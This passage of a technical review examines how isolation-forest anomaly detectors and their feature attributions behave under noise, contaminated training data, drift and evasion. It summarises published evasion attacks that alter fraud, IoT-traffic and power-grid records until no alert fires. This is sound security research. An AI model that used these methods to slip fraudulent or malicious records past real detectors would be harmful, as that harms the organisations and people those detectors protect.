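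Averaging Local-DIFFI's credit over many trees only partly reveals such differences. Kartha and colleagues tested Local-DIFFI and their own method on two clusters of points in a plane. For points far to the right, which are anomalous mostly because of their horizontal position, their method assigned that feature a share of the credit close to 1, while Local-DIFFI assigned it about 0.6. Both methods ranked the features correctly, but an analyst who read 0.6 as a share of responsibility would wrongly conclude that the vertical position mattered almost as much.

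The new method is less reliable when the forest's training data contains no comparable anomalies. When the forest was trained only on normal points, the method's attributions were correct mainly near the clusters, because the forest had made few cuts elsewhere. The method also divided credit more evenly among the features for points that were not in the training data. A detector trained on clean data may therefore give its worst explanations for the most unusual records.

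Diop's depth-weighted votes did no better than chance, but Diop calls them the simplest reading of an isolation forest and does not take their failure as evidence against more elaborate methods.

The method with the better theory can also do worse in practice. In *Evaluating Tree Explanation Methods for Anomaly Reasoning*, Sharma, Mirzan and colleagues (2020) compared TreeInterpreter, which implements the Saabas method, with the SHAP package on a random forest that predicted how long database queries take. They took pairs of runs that differed in one system setting, such as the available memory, and subtracted one run's attributions from the other's. The changed setting should show the largest difference, and it did in 76% of cases with TreeInterpreter and 64% with SHAP. When they changed the settings directly in the data, the figures were 82% and 61%. TreeInterpreter was also faster, taking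 0.058 seconds per record against 3.44 for SHAP.

The test favours methods that keep the effect of each feature separate. Shapley values divide the effect of an interaction among the features involved, so a change in memory can correctly alter the attribution of the index setting as well. SHAP tended to rank the index setting first whichever setting had changed, often putting the changed setting second or third. The changed setting was in SHAP's top three in 88% of cases, compared with 96% for TreeInterpreter. The older TreeInterpreter still gave a more useful list for an engineer who wants to know which setting to change back.

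## Noise, contaminated training data and drift

Attributions can be uncertain even when nothing disturbs the detector. In daily use, noise, contaminated training data and drift can make them even less reliable, without any attack while the detector is running. Three studies from 2026 measured these effects, but each used different data and detectors, so their results cannot be combined into one ranking.

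### Noise that leaves the alert unchanged

If noise changes a detector's output, the explanation should change too. A test of an explanation's stability therefore has to keep the output nearly constant. Tolay (2026) ran such a test in *Beyond Detection Accuracy*, on detectors of attacks on Internet of Things devices.

The data came from CICIoT2023, a public collection of traffic from a test network of 105 devices under 33 kinds of attack. More than half of its 46.8 million records were exact copies of others. Tolay removed the copies, because a record that appears in both the training and the test data makes a detector look better than it is. Tolay then trained three tree models on the same five million labelled records: a single decision tree, a random forest of 150 trees and an XGBoost model of 300 trees. On a test set with equal numbers of attacks and harmless records, each detected about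 97% of the attacks. The false-positive rate was 0.2% for the forest, 0.5% for XGBoost and 1.0% for the single tree.

TreeSHAP explained all three models. The stability test had four steps:

1. Take 100 test records, half of them attacks.
2. Add small changes to nine continuous features, such as the packet rate and the time between packets. The scale of the changes is 1% of the feature's interquartile range, the spread of the middle half of its values. Flags and counts stay as they are.
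3. Keep a changed copy only if the model predicts the same class and its attack probability moves by at most 0.05. Each record gets ten attempts, and the test uses up to five successful copies.
4. Compare the attributions of the original with those of each copy.

Tolay measured top-five overlap by dividing the number of features in both top-five lists by the number in either. Identical lists score 1, and lists that differ in one feature score 4/6, or 0.67. The relative change in the table measures how far all the attributions moved in proportion to their size.

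| | Top-five overlap | Rank correlation | Relative change, all records | Relative change, attacks | Relative change, harmless records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.885 | 0.985 | 0.097 | 0.144 | 0.048 |
| Decision tree | 0.866 | 0.981 | 0.162 | 0.279 | 0.046 |
| XGBoost | 0.783 | 0.961 | 0.189 | 0.242 | 0.135 |

XGBoost's top-five overlap is clearly lower than that of the forest and the single tree, which are too close to separate. In the median case, noise replaced one feature in XGBoost's top five and none in the top five of either other model. Halving the noise raised XGBoost's overlap only to 0.818, and doubling the noise lowered the overlap to 0.749.

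The single tree's results are consistent with attributions that move in steps. Most noise barely changed the tree's explanation, but the rest changed it sharply. The tree's median relative change was 0.037, below the forest's 0.045, yet its average was much higher than the forest's.

Attributions changed more for attacks than for harmless traffic in all three models, about six times as much in the single tree and three times as much in the forest. *Class Weighting versus Amount Conditioning in Credit-Card Fraud Detection* (2026) reports a similar gap over time. With a fixed model, attributions moved by 0.057 for fraud cases and by 0.012 for all transactions, where 0 means no change. An average over all traffic can therefore hide changes in the explanations that analysts read.

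Part of XGBoost's disadvantage may come from the scale of its output. By default, TreeSHAP divides the probability among the features for a random forest, but the log-odds for XGBoost. Log-odds of 3 and 6 correspond to probabilities of 0.953 and 0.998. Such a pair would satisfy Tolay's rule because the probabilities differ by less than 0.05, but the sums of XGBoost's attributions would differ by 3.

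The rule also removes some of the hardest cases. For two of the 100 records, none of the ten copies passed with XGBoost. These records presumably lay close to the boundary between attack and harmless traffic, where an analyst most needs an explanation. The noise may also have produced some impossible records, because it changed the standard deviation and the variance separately even though one determines the other.

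The random forest was the most stable model but the slowest to explain. TreeSHAP took 701 seconds to explain 5,000 records for the forest, compared with 5.6 seconds for the single tree and 1.5 seconds for XGBoost. The forest's trees could be 20 levels deep, while XGBoost's were limited to eight, and TreeSHAP takes longer on deeper trees.

Explaining only the flagged records would have halved the work on the balanced test set but left every missed attack unexplained. Tolay therefore also explained unflagged records whose attack probability exceeded a low threshold, chosen to include about 95% of the missed attacks. For XGBoost, this saved 23% of the work on the balanced test set but less than 3% on the original test data, where about 95% of records are attacks. The savings should be larger on most real networks, which see far fewer attacks.

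All of Tolay's models learned from labels, so the results may not carry over to isolation forests, which train without them. Labels help a model ignore useless measurements. *ADBench* (2022), a benchmark of 30 detectors on 57 datasets, added noise features to the data. At the highest noise level, 50%, no supervised detector lost more than 5% of its performance, while detectors with few or no labels lost up to 10%. An isolation forest picks features at random, so it is as likely to cut on a noise feature as on a useful one.

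### Anomalies in the training data

Kamiguchi and Nishio (2026), in *Robust Unsupervised Network Intrusion Detection via Federated Learning with Selective Aggregation*, point out that developers often collect training traffic from routers in live networks, where infected devices may already be active. They cite a security report of a 2% monthly infection rate in residential networks. A detector trained on such contaminated data can learn to treat traffic from infected devices as normal.

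Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, compared how 11 detectors cope with this. Their data came from SWaT, a water treatment testbed for security research, and consisted of about 450,000 records with 44 features. Attacks made up 12% of the records. The detectors trained only on records labelled normal, which the researchers contaminated in three ways:

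- Random injection adds randomly chosen attack records as if they were normal. A badly labelled archive could have this effect.
- Similarity-targeted injection adds the attack records that lie closest to the average normal record.
- Feature noise adds no records but blurs some of the normal ones, with a standard deviation of 15% of each feature's own.

The added or blurred records amounted to 1%, 3%, 5% or 10% of the normal training data, making 12 conditions in all. The researchers measured performance by the F1 score, which combines the share of attacks that a detector flags with the share of its alerts that are real attacks, and is 1 for a perfect detector. The table shows eight of the detectors. For the other three, the largest falls in F1 were between 0.126 and 0.302.

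| Detector | Basis of the score | F1, clean training data | Attacks missed, clean training data | Largest fall in F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder | Error of a neural network in reconstructing a sequence | 0.881 | 20% | 0.442 |
| LOF | Density around the record compared with its neighbours' | 0.876 | 14% | 0.660 |
| ABOD | Angles between the record and its neighbours | 0.874 | 20% | 0.674 |
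| KNN | Distance to the fifth-nearest training record | 0.848 | 23% | 0.648 |
| One-class SVM | Boundary around the normal data | 0.814 | 29% | 0.068 |
| PCA | Error after compressing the record | 0.813 | 31% | 0.045 |
| HBOS | Histogram of each feature | 0.771 | 34% | 0.007 |
| Isolation forest | Path length | 0.733 | 42% | 0.000 |

Contaminating the training data with only 1% randomly injected attack records lowered F1 to 0.398 for LOF, 0.335 for KNN and 0.305 for ABOD. These three had been among the best five detectors on clean data, but they now ranked far below the isolation forest, which had been tenth of 11. No condition measurably lowered the isolation forest's F1. Feature noise had little effect on any detector, though the researchers tested only one noise level.

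However, the isolation forest had fewer detections to lose, because it missed 42% of the attacks even after clean training. Those it caught were probably conspicuous enough to stand out in contaminated data too. Ozbek and colleagues also chose each detector's threshold to maximise F1, so the detectors ran at different false-positive rates. The published figures imply a rate of about 0.1% for the isolation forest and 1.5% for LOF, so a comparison at equal rates might narrow the gap on clean data. The researchers prefer PCA and the one-class SVM, which were nearly as stable as the isolation forest and caught more attacks.

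### Why random splits resist contamination, and where they fail

KNN scores a record using only its nearest neighbours. Suppose ordinary payments are spread evenly between 0 and 100 euros, and a fraudulent payment is 1,000 euros. Its fifth-nearest neighbour is more than 900 euros away. If five frauds within two euros of it get into the training data, that distance falls to two euros at most, and the payment looks ordinary. This happens whether the training data contain a thousand ordinary payments or a million.

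For an isolation forest, the share of planted records matters more than their number, because each tree sees only a small subsample. At 1% contamination, a subsample of 256 records contains two or three planted ones on average. *Theoretical Investigation on Inductive Bias of Isolation Forest* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) derives the exact formula for the expected number of cuts needed to isolate a record when there is a single feature. A lone fraud of 1,000 euros needs 1.1 cuts. In a subsample of 253 ordinary payments and three frauds of 1,000, 1,001 and 1,002 euros, the outer two frauds need 2.6 cuts and the middle one needs 3.1, while an ordinary payment of 50 euros needs nearly 12. The frauds still need far fewer cuts because most random cuts fall in the wide gap between 100 and 1,000 euros.

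This protection weakens as the planted group grows. In the water treatment study, planted records make up at most 9% of the training data, or about 23 in a subsample of 256. If these were all frauds one euro apart, isolating the middle one would take 7.1 cuts, slightly more than the 7.0 for an ordinary payment at the lower end of the normal range. Zheng and colleagues prove that the gap needed to detect a group of anomalies grows with the square of the group's size. Planting many near-copies of one attack would therefore probably do more harm than random injection, which spreads the planted records over different attacks.

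Isolation forests also have trouble detecting an anomaly that lies between two groups of normal records, because a cut that separates it from one group leaves it with the other. The distance from both groups needed to detect it grows with the square root of the number of normal records.

Detectors were less robust in other experiments. When *ADBench* repeated each anomaly six times in the training and test data, the median unsupervised detector lost 16% of its performance. An isolation forest cannot separate identical records. *Deep Isolation Forest for Anomaly Detection* (2022) varied contamination between 0% and 10% and found ensembles of neural networks more robust than methods based on the isolation forest. On one synthetic dataset in *Improved Anomaly Detection by Using the Attention-Based Isolation Forest* (2022), the isolation forest's F1 fell as the training data grew. The paper links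 this to masking, in which anomalies hide one another, and names subsampling as the known remedy.

KNN and LOF also failed partly because of their settings. Ozbek and colleagues tuned only PCA, the SVM and the neural networks, not KNN or LOF. Five planted neighbours are enough to fool a detector that uses the fifth neighbour, but not one that uses the five-hundredth. Zheng and colleagues show that KNN can detect a group of anomalies if it uses many more neighbours than the group has members, although too many neighbours can hide a single anomaly.

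The way they split their data also made the planted records unusually harmful. For most detectors, they split the records at random, so neighbouring moments of the same attack could end up in both the training and the test data. Many planted records were therefore probably near-copies of attacks the detector later had to find. A new attack would have fewer near-copies among the planted records.

In another respect, the test was lenient because the researchers used clean, labelled data to choose a new threshold after each contamination. An operator without labels might instead flag every record that scores as high as the top 1% of the training data. If attacks make up 9% of the training data and the forest correctly gives them the highest scores, this threshold still catches only about one in nine of them.

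Ozbek and colleagues did not examine explanations, but the payment example suggests how contamination would affect them. A single cut on the amount can separate a lone fraud from the other payments. If the subsample contains two other frauds, isolating it may take two further cuts, and in a detector with many features these can fall on any feature in which the three frauds differ. If they fall on two irrelevant features, Local-DIFFI would give the amount and each of those features the same credit, 1/3 − 1/8, or about 0.21. ExIFFI, which weights a cut by how far it narrows the group, would give the amount 256/3, or about 85, and each of the other two features at most 2. Contamination should therefore obscure the relevant feature in Local-DIFFI's list sooner than in ExIFFI's.

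### Drift without a changed fraud pattern

In *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, Ozechi (2026) used ExIFFI to track an isolation forest's explanations over time. The data were about 590,000 payments with 376 features from IEEE-CIS, a public fraud dataset. Ozechi trained the forest on the earliest 60% of the payments, kept it fixed, and split the rest into four consecutive windows of 59,054 payments each.

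The relationship between the inputs and fraud can change as well as the inputs themselves, which is called concept drift. Ozechi wanted to study drift in the inputs alone, and tested for both kinds of drift.

Ozechi compared each input feature's distribution in the training period with its distribution in each window. Between 54% and 70% of the features differed significantly, depending on the window. The test measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. Many of the differences may have been tiny, because with samples this large a gap of less than 0.01 is significant. The largest gap for any feature was between 0.16 and 0.23.

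To check whether the fraud pattern had changed, Ozechi trained a random forest on the labelled payments of the training period and found no significant loss of performance in any later window. Ozechi also used a classifier to tell whether a payment came from the training period or the later window, and it was right about 68% to 70% of the time. If the fraud pattern had changed, adding the fraud label to its inputs should have made the classifier more accurate, but the improvement was no greater than expected by chance.

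Dasari (2026) found a similar result with the same dataset in *When to Retrain*. Between the first and second halves of the data, 190 of 428 features shifted, but performance did not consistently drop. Dasari therefore excluded the dataset from a study of retraining.

Only 3% to 4% of payments are fraudulent, so even a large change in how fraud looks would affect few payments, and the test with the fraud label might not detect it. An isolation forest does not use the labels, so a change in what counts as fraud cannot alter a payment's score or the explanation for it. Such a change does matter for interpreting the forest's detection performance, because F1 fell from only 0.27 in the first window to 0.20 in the last.

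### The median-replacement test

Ozechi measured fidelity with a form of deletion test:

1. Rank the features of a payment by their ExIFFI importance.
2. Replace the top five with their medians from the training period.
3. Score the payment again and divide the absolute change by the original score.
4. Do the same with five randomly chosen features as a control.

Replacing the features ExIFFI chose changed the score by an average of 3.49% in the first window, then 3.37%, 3.27% and 3.17% in the next three. This decline is the 9.1% fall in fidelity that the paper reports. ExIFFI still clearly finds features that matter more than most others. Replacing one feature it chose changed the score 24 times as much as replacing a random one, and replacing 20 changed it 12 times as much as replacing 20 random ones.

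The fall in the score is small. In a forest with the usual subsamples of 256 records, a 3.49% fall means the average path is 0.52 cuts longer, and a 3.17% fall means it is 0.48 cuts longer. Ozechi's measure also doesn't distinguish a rise in the score from a fall, so a rise counts as equally good evidence.

Drift from the training data may not be the cause either. Ozechi also trained a separate forest on each of the four windows and tested each forest on all four. The table shows the average change in score for three of the five forests.

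| Training data | Window 1 | Window 2 | Window 3 | Window 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 60% of payments | 3.49% | 3.37% | 3.27% | 3.17% |
| Window 2 | 3.35% | 2.90% | 3.08% | 3.04% |
| Window 4 | 3.06% | 2.90% | 2.90% | 2.89% |

The forest trained on window 4 had its lowest fidelity on window 4, its own training data, and its highest on window 1. If distance from the training data lowered fidelity, the opposite should have happened. It seems more likely that the later payments shared some property, such as fewer extreme values, that made replacing five features less effective in every forest. The fidelity of the forest trained on window 2 also changed more between two adjacent windows than the original forest's did over all four, so a steady fall of 9.1% is hard to tell from ordinary variation.

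F1 fell by 24% while fidelity fell by 9.1%, and Ozechi acknowledges that the two "degrade together". An operator who tracked F1 would have seen a much larger drop than one who tracked fidelity. The data therefore do not support Ozechi's argument for monitoring fidelity separately, which is that detection metrics do not reveal its loss. A better argument is that the fidelity test needs no labels. Confirmed fraud labels often arrive with a delay, as *Class Weighting versus Amount Conditioning in Credit-Card Fraud Detection* notes, but an operator can run the test on the day of the alert by replacing features with medians.

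The ranking of the features changed little between adjacent windows, with a rank correlation of 0.81 to 0.83 for the original forest. However, how stable attributions appear depends on the measure. In *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (2025), the overall similarity of the attributions between years was 0.991 to 0.998, but the agreement between their rankings was only 0.758 to 0.912. A few large attributions can dominate the overall similarity and hide changes in order among the rest.

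### What five features tell an analyst

The top five features held 18% of the total importance in the first window and 17% in the last. Almost all of the 376 features received some importance. Ozechi summarises the spread as an effective number of features, which is the number of equally important features that would give the same spread. This number rose from 206 to 222.

Much of this spread follows from how isolation forests work. In a forest of 100 trees, a payment can go through 800 tests, or only about two for each of the 376 features. Five features account for about 11 of those tests on average, so replacing five usually cannot change the score much. ExIFFI adds to the spread because it gives some credit even to cuts that remove few records. The method of Kartha and colleagues gives such cuts no credit, so it would probably produce a more concentrated list.

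Overlap between features may also contribute. If several features record nearly the same thing, replacing one leaves the others unchanged, and the resulting mismatch can itself keep the score high.

An analyst can therefore read the top five as the features that individually mattered most, but not as the reason for the alert. In the hospital example, a reviewer could perhaps settle the case by checking the provider mismatch, but here more than 80% of the importance lies outside the list. Even if an investigation found an innocent reason for all five values, the score would typically fall only slightly, for example from 0.600 to about 0.580. That would cancel the alert only if the payment's score was already close to the threshold.

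A more useful test would count how many features a tester has to replace, in order of importance, before the alert disappears. If it usually takes three, a list of five is enough, but if it takes 60, no short list can explain the alert, and the analyst should know that. Testers can also keep the top features and replace all the others. *When Does Shapley-Guided Ensembling Help?* (2026) tests fraud models both ways, first masking the top five, ten or 15 features and then keeping only those features.

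### Old explanations after retraining

Organisations often keep the explanation of an alert on file when they replace the detector. Ozechi tested whether the original forest's explanations still describe a newer forest. The newer forests had trained on all the data up to the window in question, although the paper's methods section describes only forests trained on single windows. Replacing the five features named in the original forest's explanation changed the new forest's score by 2.7% to 3.0%. Replacing the new forest's own top five changed it by 3.6% to 4.1%, and replacing random features changed it by about 0.2%. The old explanations therefore kept 72% to 77% of the effect of new ones.

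This share was 75% in the first window and 72% in the last, with no clear trend, and Ozechi interprets the gap as a constant loss from using an old explanation. But the gap may have little to do with drift, because two isolation forests trained on the same data also differ by chance, and with only about two tests per feature that difference could be large. The experiment lacks a control, which would be a second forest trained on the original data with a different random seed. If the original explanations also kept only 75% of the effect on that forest, the randomness of the forests would explain the whole gap, and using more trees would shrink it.

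Supervised models can also perform equally well while using different features. In Tolay's study, XGBoost's built-in importance measure put most of the weight on a single feature. When Tolay retrained the model without that feature, F1 went from 0.98560 to 0.98557. An explanation of the first model would have emphasised a feature that the second did not have, and the detection results would not have revealed this difference.

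Ozechi's recommendation to regenerate explanations after every update is sound whatever the cause of the gap, and ExIFFI does this with little computation. If someone has already acted on an alert, the organisation should also keep the old model, or at least the original explanation, because a new explanation would describe a detector that never raised that alert. All of Ozechi's figures come from one dataset, one kind of detector and one explainer. The figures could be quite different for a dataset with 20 features instead of 376, since each feature would take part in about 40 tests instead of two.

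## Evading an isolation forest

Noise, contamination and drift can weaken a detector without anyone targeting a particular alert, but an attacker hiding an anomaly looks for a change to the record that removes its alert. To evade an isolation forest, the change must lengthen the record's average path across many random trees, so crossing a single split threshold is rarely enough.

### How far the path must lengthen

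Take a forest of 100 trees with subsamples of 256 records, which raises an alert at scores above 0.6. Solving the score formula for the path length gives the point at which the alert disappears:

E[h(x)] = −log₂(0.6) × c(256) ≈ 0.737 × 10.24 ≈ 7.55

To hide a record with a mean path of 4, the attacker has to add an average of 3.55 cuts per tree, or 355 across the forest. Moving the record in one tree from a leaf at depth 4 to an ordinary path of 10.24 only lowers the score from 0.763 to 0.760, so the attacker needs the same effect in about 57 of the 100 trees. An alert threshold of 0.55 would raise the required mean path to 8.84, but the forest would also flag more normal records.

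### A forest of four trees

A toy forest with two features, amount and hour, shows when changing one feature is enough. Each tree was trained on 254 ordinary payments of up to 100 euros made between 08:00 and 20:00, one payment of 1,000 euros at noon, and one of 50 euros at 03:00. The first two tests in each tree isolate the two unusual payments:

- Tree 1: amount above 700, then hour before 06:00
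- Tree 2: amount above 400, then hour before 04:00
- Tree 3: hour before 05:00, then amount above 550
- Tree 4: hour before 07:00, then amount above 250

A payment that meets either condition ends in a leaf at that point. A payment that meets neither stays with the ordinary payments down to the depth limit of 8, and for simplicity its path length always counts as 10. The last two columns give the Local-DIFFI attributions, assuming that these long paths test each feature four times.

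| Payment | Paths in trees 1 to 4 | Mean path | Score | Amount | Hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 euros, 12:00 | 1, 1, 2, 2 | 1.5 | 0.90 | 0.625 | 0.375 |
| 600 euros, 12:00 | 10, 1, 2, 2 | 3.75 | 0.78 | 0.232 | 0.125 |
| 500 euros, 12:00 | 10, 1, 10, 2 | 5.75 | 0.68 | 0.125 | 0.042 |
| 300 euros, 12:00 | 10, 10, 10, 2 | 8 | 0.58 | 0.029 | 0.029 |
| 1,000 euros, 03:00 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0.93 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
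| 50 euros, 03:00 | 2, 2, 1, 1 | 1.5 | 0.90 | 0.375 | 0.625 |

At noon, lowering the amount to 300 euros removes the alert, even though 300 euros is three times the largest ordinary payment. Tree 4 still isolates the payment, but the other three trees outweigh it. At 03:00, lowering the amount to 50 euros barely changes the score, because the hour isolates the payment in every tree.

Changing one feature also fails when the anomaly is spread over many features. In a forest of 100 trees, a record with a mean path of 4 goes through 400 tests. If the data have 81 features, each feature is tested about five times, so normalising one feature can change the path in about five trees. Changing the path in 57 trees would require normalising roughly a dozen features or more.

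Zheng and colleagues show that, with a single feature, the expected path length of a new value changes linearly between its two nearest training values. With the earlier payments of 1, 2, 3 and 10, it rises from 1.24 at 10 to 2.5 at 3, and is 1.87 halfway between. Beyond the largest training value it doesn't change, because no cut falls there. A forest trained only on payments of up to 100 euros therefore gives 1,000 euros the same score as 101, so an attacker gains nothing by lowering the amount from 1,000 to 101.

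### The explanation as the point moves

As long as the noon payment still triggers an alert, Local-DIFFI ranks the amount first. The amount's share of the total attribution rises from 63% at 1,000 euros to 75% at 500, even though the total falls from 1 to 0.17. An analyst who sees only the ranking would not notice how weak the evidence has become.

At 300 euros, the amount and the hour tie, because only tree 4 still adds to the scores and it tested both features on a path of length 2. ExIFFI would still score the amount at about 21 and the hour at 1.7, if each later cut on the long paths halves the records. In practice, an analyst would see neither set of scores, because there is no longer an alert to explain.

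In the 03:00 case, the alert remains but its explanation changes. The amount and the hour tie in importance at 1,000 euros, and the hour ranks first at 50 euros, which is correct because 50 euros is an ordinary amount. But Local-DIFFI still gives the amount a score of 0.375, for tests that removed only one other record.

### An attack that reads the trees

In *Assessing Evasion Attacks on Tree-Based Machine Learning Models*, Koball, Wang and colleagues (2025) presented three evasion algorithms and found that a decision tree, a random forest, AdaBoost (an older form of boosting) and an isolation forest could all be evaded. They used RT-IoT2022, a collection of traffic from Internet of Things devices. Evading the isolation forest required significantly larger changes than evading the supervised models.

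Wang (2026), in *Securing Machine Learning*, a set of seminar slides, gives the details. Against a single tree, the attack lists the leaves with the desired output, works out which tests the record would have to pass differently to reach each one, and picks the leaf that needs the smallest change. Against an ensemble, it does the following:

1. Attack each tree separately and collect the changed records as candidates.
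2. If a candidate evades the whole ensemble, stop.
3. Otherwise, continue from the candidate with the best balance between progress towards evasion and the size of the change.

The leaves of an isolation forest have no labels, so the attack generates one candidate for every leaf. It measures progress by the distance between the candidate's mean path length and the target −log₂(t) × c(n), where t is the alert threshold. This formula gave 7.55 above.

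The models were trained on 9,266 records with 81 features. The table shows the size of the changes to 1,000 records, measured as the Euclidean distance between each original record and its changed version. These figures appear to be for hiding anomalies, judging by the order of the captions on the slide.

| Target | F1 before the attack | Mean change | Median change | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
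| Decision tree | 0.989 | 0.003 | 0.0004 | 0.11 |
| Random forest | 0.993 | 0.068 | 0.031 | 0.92 |
| AdaBoost | 0.994 | 0.004 | 0.0006 | 0.17 |
| Isolation forest | 0.857 | 5.62 | 1.99 | 438 |

The median change for the isolation forest is about 64 times that for the random forest. The isolation forest also needed by far the largest changes in the opposite direction, which makes normal records look anomalous, with a mean of 6.57. The results for that direction contain at least one misprint, because the random forest's mean exceeds its maximum.

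Much of the difference probably comes from how the trees choose their thresholds. A supervised tree may place a threshold in a gap of a thousandth of a unit if that separates the labels, and an attacker then only has to move a point across that gap. An isolation forest chooses its thresholds at random, so they seldom fall in such a narrow gap, and an attacker has to move a point a long way to cross enough of them.

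Part of the difference may come from how the attack scores a change. It adds the squared distance from the target to the squared size of the change. For an isolation forest, the distance is measured in cuts, so a shortfall of 3.55 cuts weighs as much as a change of 3.55. For the supervised ensembles, the first term is based on the share of trees that vote for the desired class. With two classes it can't exceed 0.25, the weight of a change of 0.5. The search therefore tolerates larger changes against the isolation forest. This alone is unlikely to account for a 64-fold difference. The table shows only the changes the attack found, and smaller ones may exist.

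The absolute sizes of the changes are also hard to interpret because the slides do not give the scale of the features. If every feature ran from 0 to 1, no two records could be more than 9 apart. The largest change was 438, so either the features are not all on that scale or the change went outside the range.

### An earlier attack with a different ranking

In *Towards Adversarial Realism and Robust Learning for IoT Intrusion Detection and Classification*, Vitorino, Praça and Maia (2023) evaded an isolation forest with a general black-box attack. Koball and colleagues later presented what they believed was the first effective evasion attack against an isolation forest, and theirs may be the first designed around the forest's path lengths. The earlier method used only the predicted class and made up to 30 attempts per record. It also kept the changed values within ranges and combinations seen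 in the same kind of attack. Without such limits, an attacker could slow a flood of requests until it looked harmless, but the flood would then no longer overload the server.

On Bot-IoT, a public dataset of botnet traffic, the attack reduced the isolation forest's detection rate from just under 85% to 34%. LightGBM did worse, at 26%, but the random forest and XGBoost did better. The isolation forest was therefore not consistently harder to evade than supervised trees. However, half of its training data were attacks, which violates the method's assumption that anomalies are rare.

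On a second dataset, IoT-23, an isolation forest trained with an additional, slightly changed copy of each attack record still detected 99.98% of the attacks after the evasion attempt. This figure covers only malicious traffic, and *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* (2026) points out that a model that flags everything would appear perfectly robust on such a measure. That study tests evasion by moving attack traffic step by step towards the average harmless record, and keeps unchanged harmless traffic in the test set. A false-positive rate for the isolation forest would show whether the 99.98% reflects robustness or indiscriminate flagging.

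### Low detection behind a high AUROC

Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, tested detectors including an isolation forest of 200 trees and an autoencoder, a neural network whose anomaly score is its error in reconstructing the record. Both learned only from harmless traffic in a corrected version of CIC-IDS2017, a public dataset of network attacks, so every attack was new to them. Zaro fixed the false-positive rate at 1% by setting the alert threshold at the score that 1% of a separate set of harmless records exceeded.

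The table compares the detection rate with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack record scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

| Attack | Isolation forest, detected | Isolation forest, AUROC | Autoencoder, detected | Autoencoder, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | 0.3% | 0.884 | 4.7% | 0.855 |
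| Distributed denial of service | 0.0% | 0.883 | 0.6% | 0.959 |
| Port scan | 61.0% | 0.973 | 17.9% | 0.974 |
| Password guessing | 0.0% | 0.867 | 0.0% | 0.886 |
| Botnet | 1.7% | 0.747 | 4.5% | 0.780 |
| Web attack | 0.0% | 0.915 | 0.0% | 0.951 |
| **Mean** | **10.5%** | **0.878** | **4.6%** | **0.901** |

The isolation forest's mean of 10.5% comes almost entirely from port scans, in which an attacker probes a machine for open services. Its AUROC for password guessing is 0.867, yet it caught none of these attacks. These two results are compatible. If every attack record scored above 87% of harmless records and below the other 13%, the AUROC would be 0.87, but no threshold with a false-positive rate under 13% would catch any of the attacks.

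The AUROC averages the detection rate over all false-positive rates from 0% to 100%. Rates up to 1% contribute at most 0.01 to the total, so a detector's performance at the rate an operator would use hardly affects the AUROC. Zaro adds that harmless traffic contains many odd records, and an attack has to look stranger than nearly all of them to trigger an alert. Training only on harmless traffic may make attacks harder for an isolation forest to detect, because values beyond the training range score no higher than values at its edge.

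Zaro then attacked both detectors with SimBA, a coordinate search, which changes one feature at a time. It needs only the detector's score:

1. Pick one of the features the attacker can influence, in random order.
2. Try raising it by ε and lowering it by ε.
3. Keep a change if it lowers the anomaly score.
4. Continue with the next feature, and go through all of them twice.

With 42 such features out of 82, this takes at most 168 trial changes per record. At ε = 0.5, the isolation forest's detection rate fell from 10.5% to 0.5%, and the autoencoder's from 4.6% to 2.9%. This budget is large, since on the logarithmic scale Zaro used, a change of 0.5 multiplies or divides a typical feature by about five. Zaro treats this setting as a stress test, not a realistic attack.

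The averaging that protects an isolation forest from a single threshold crossing also helps this search. In the toy forest, the score fell from 0.90 to 0.78, 0.68 and 0.58 as the amount decreased, so the attacker could tell from each partial success which way to continue. A single decision tree's output often stays the same until the record crosses the boundary. But the search needs the exact score, and Zaro notes that deployed detectors usually reveal less.

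The same search left a random forest's detection rate at 99.8%, which reverses the ranking in Koball and colleagues' study. The attacker's freedom differed between the two tests, since Zaro allowed changes to only about half the features.

### The largest change that raises no alert

A binary search can find how far one feature can move before the detector raises an alert. Chowdhury, Li and Wang (2026), in *A Defense-Aware Explainable AI Framework for Feature-Level Vulnerability Analysis*, used this method on simulated power grids. Grid operators use measurements of demand to calculate how much each generator should produce, so an attacker who falsifies a measurement can change the generator settings. The researchers trained six detectors, including an isolation forest, on normal measurements and used them to check for falsified ones.

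For each measurement, the search starts with a range from 0 to a fixed maximum change and tests the midpoint. If the detector raises no alert, the search continues in the upper half of the range. Otherwise, it continues in the lower half. If the largest undetected change is 0.30 and the maximum is 0.5, the search tries 0.25, 0.375, 0.3125 and 0.28125, and after ten steps it is within 0.0005 of the correct value. The search covers both increases and decreases. The researchers then calculate how much the largest undetected change would alter the generator settings.

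This method is quick, but it assumes that any change larger than a detected one would also trigger an alert, which an isolation forest doesn't guarantee. Suppose a measurement is normally near either 0.1 or 0.4. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.35 might trigger an alert while raising it to 0.4 does not. The search would test 0.35 first, discard all larger changes and miss the one to 0.4.

Chowdhury and colleagues repeated the search on 5,000 records for each of three grids and ranked the measurements by the damage an undetected change could do. They then tested whether explanations could predict this ranking. For the isolation forest, the table shows how many of the top 10% of measurements each method identified. The first method uses only the Shapley values of a model that predicts the generator settings. The second divides these by the Shapley values of an autoencoder trained on normal measurements,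 to favour measurements that matter to the grid but little to a detector.

| Grid | Measurements | Found by Shapley values for the settings | Found by the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30-bus | 44 | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| 57-bus | 84 | 2 of 9 | 8 of 9 |
| 118-bus | 198 | 4 of 20 | 15 of 20 |

The most influential measurements were therefore often not the most dangerous to leave unprotected. But the study reports only how well the rankings agree, not how large the undetected changes were, so it does not show how much the isolation forest limited the attacker. The effect may have been very small. In the largest grid, a forest of 100 trees would test each of the 198 measurements at most about four times per record. Even if one falsified measurement shortened the path from 10.24 to 4 in four trees, the score would rise only from 0.50 to 0.51.

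### What a large required change is worth

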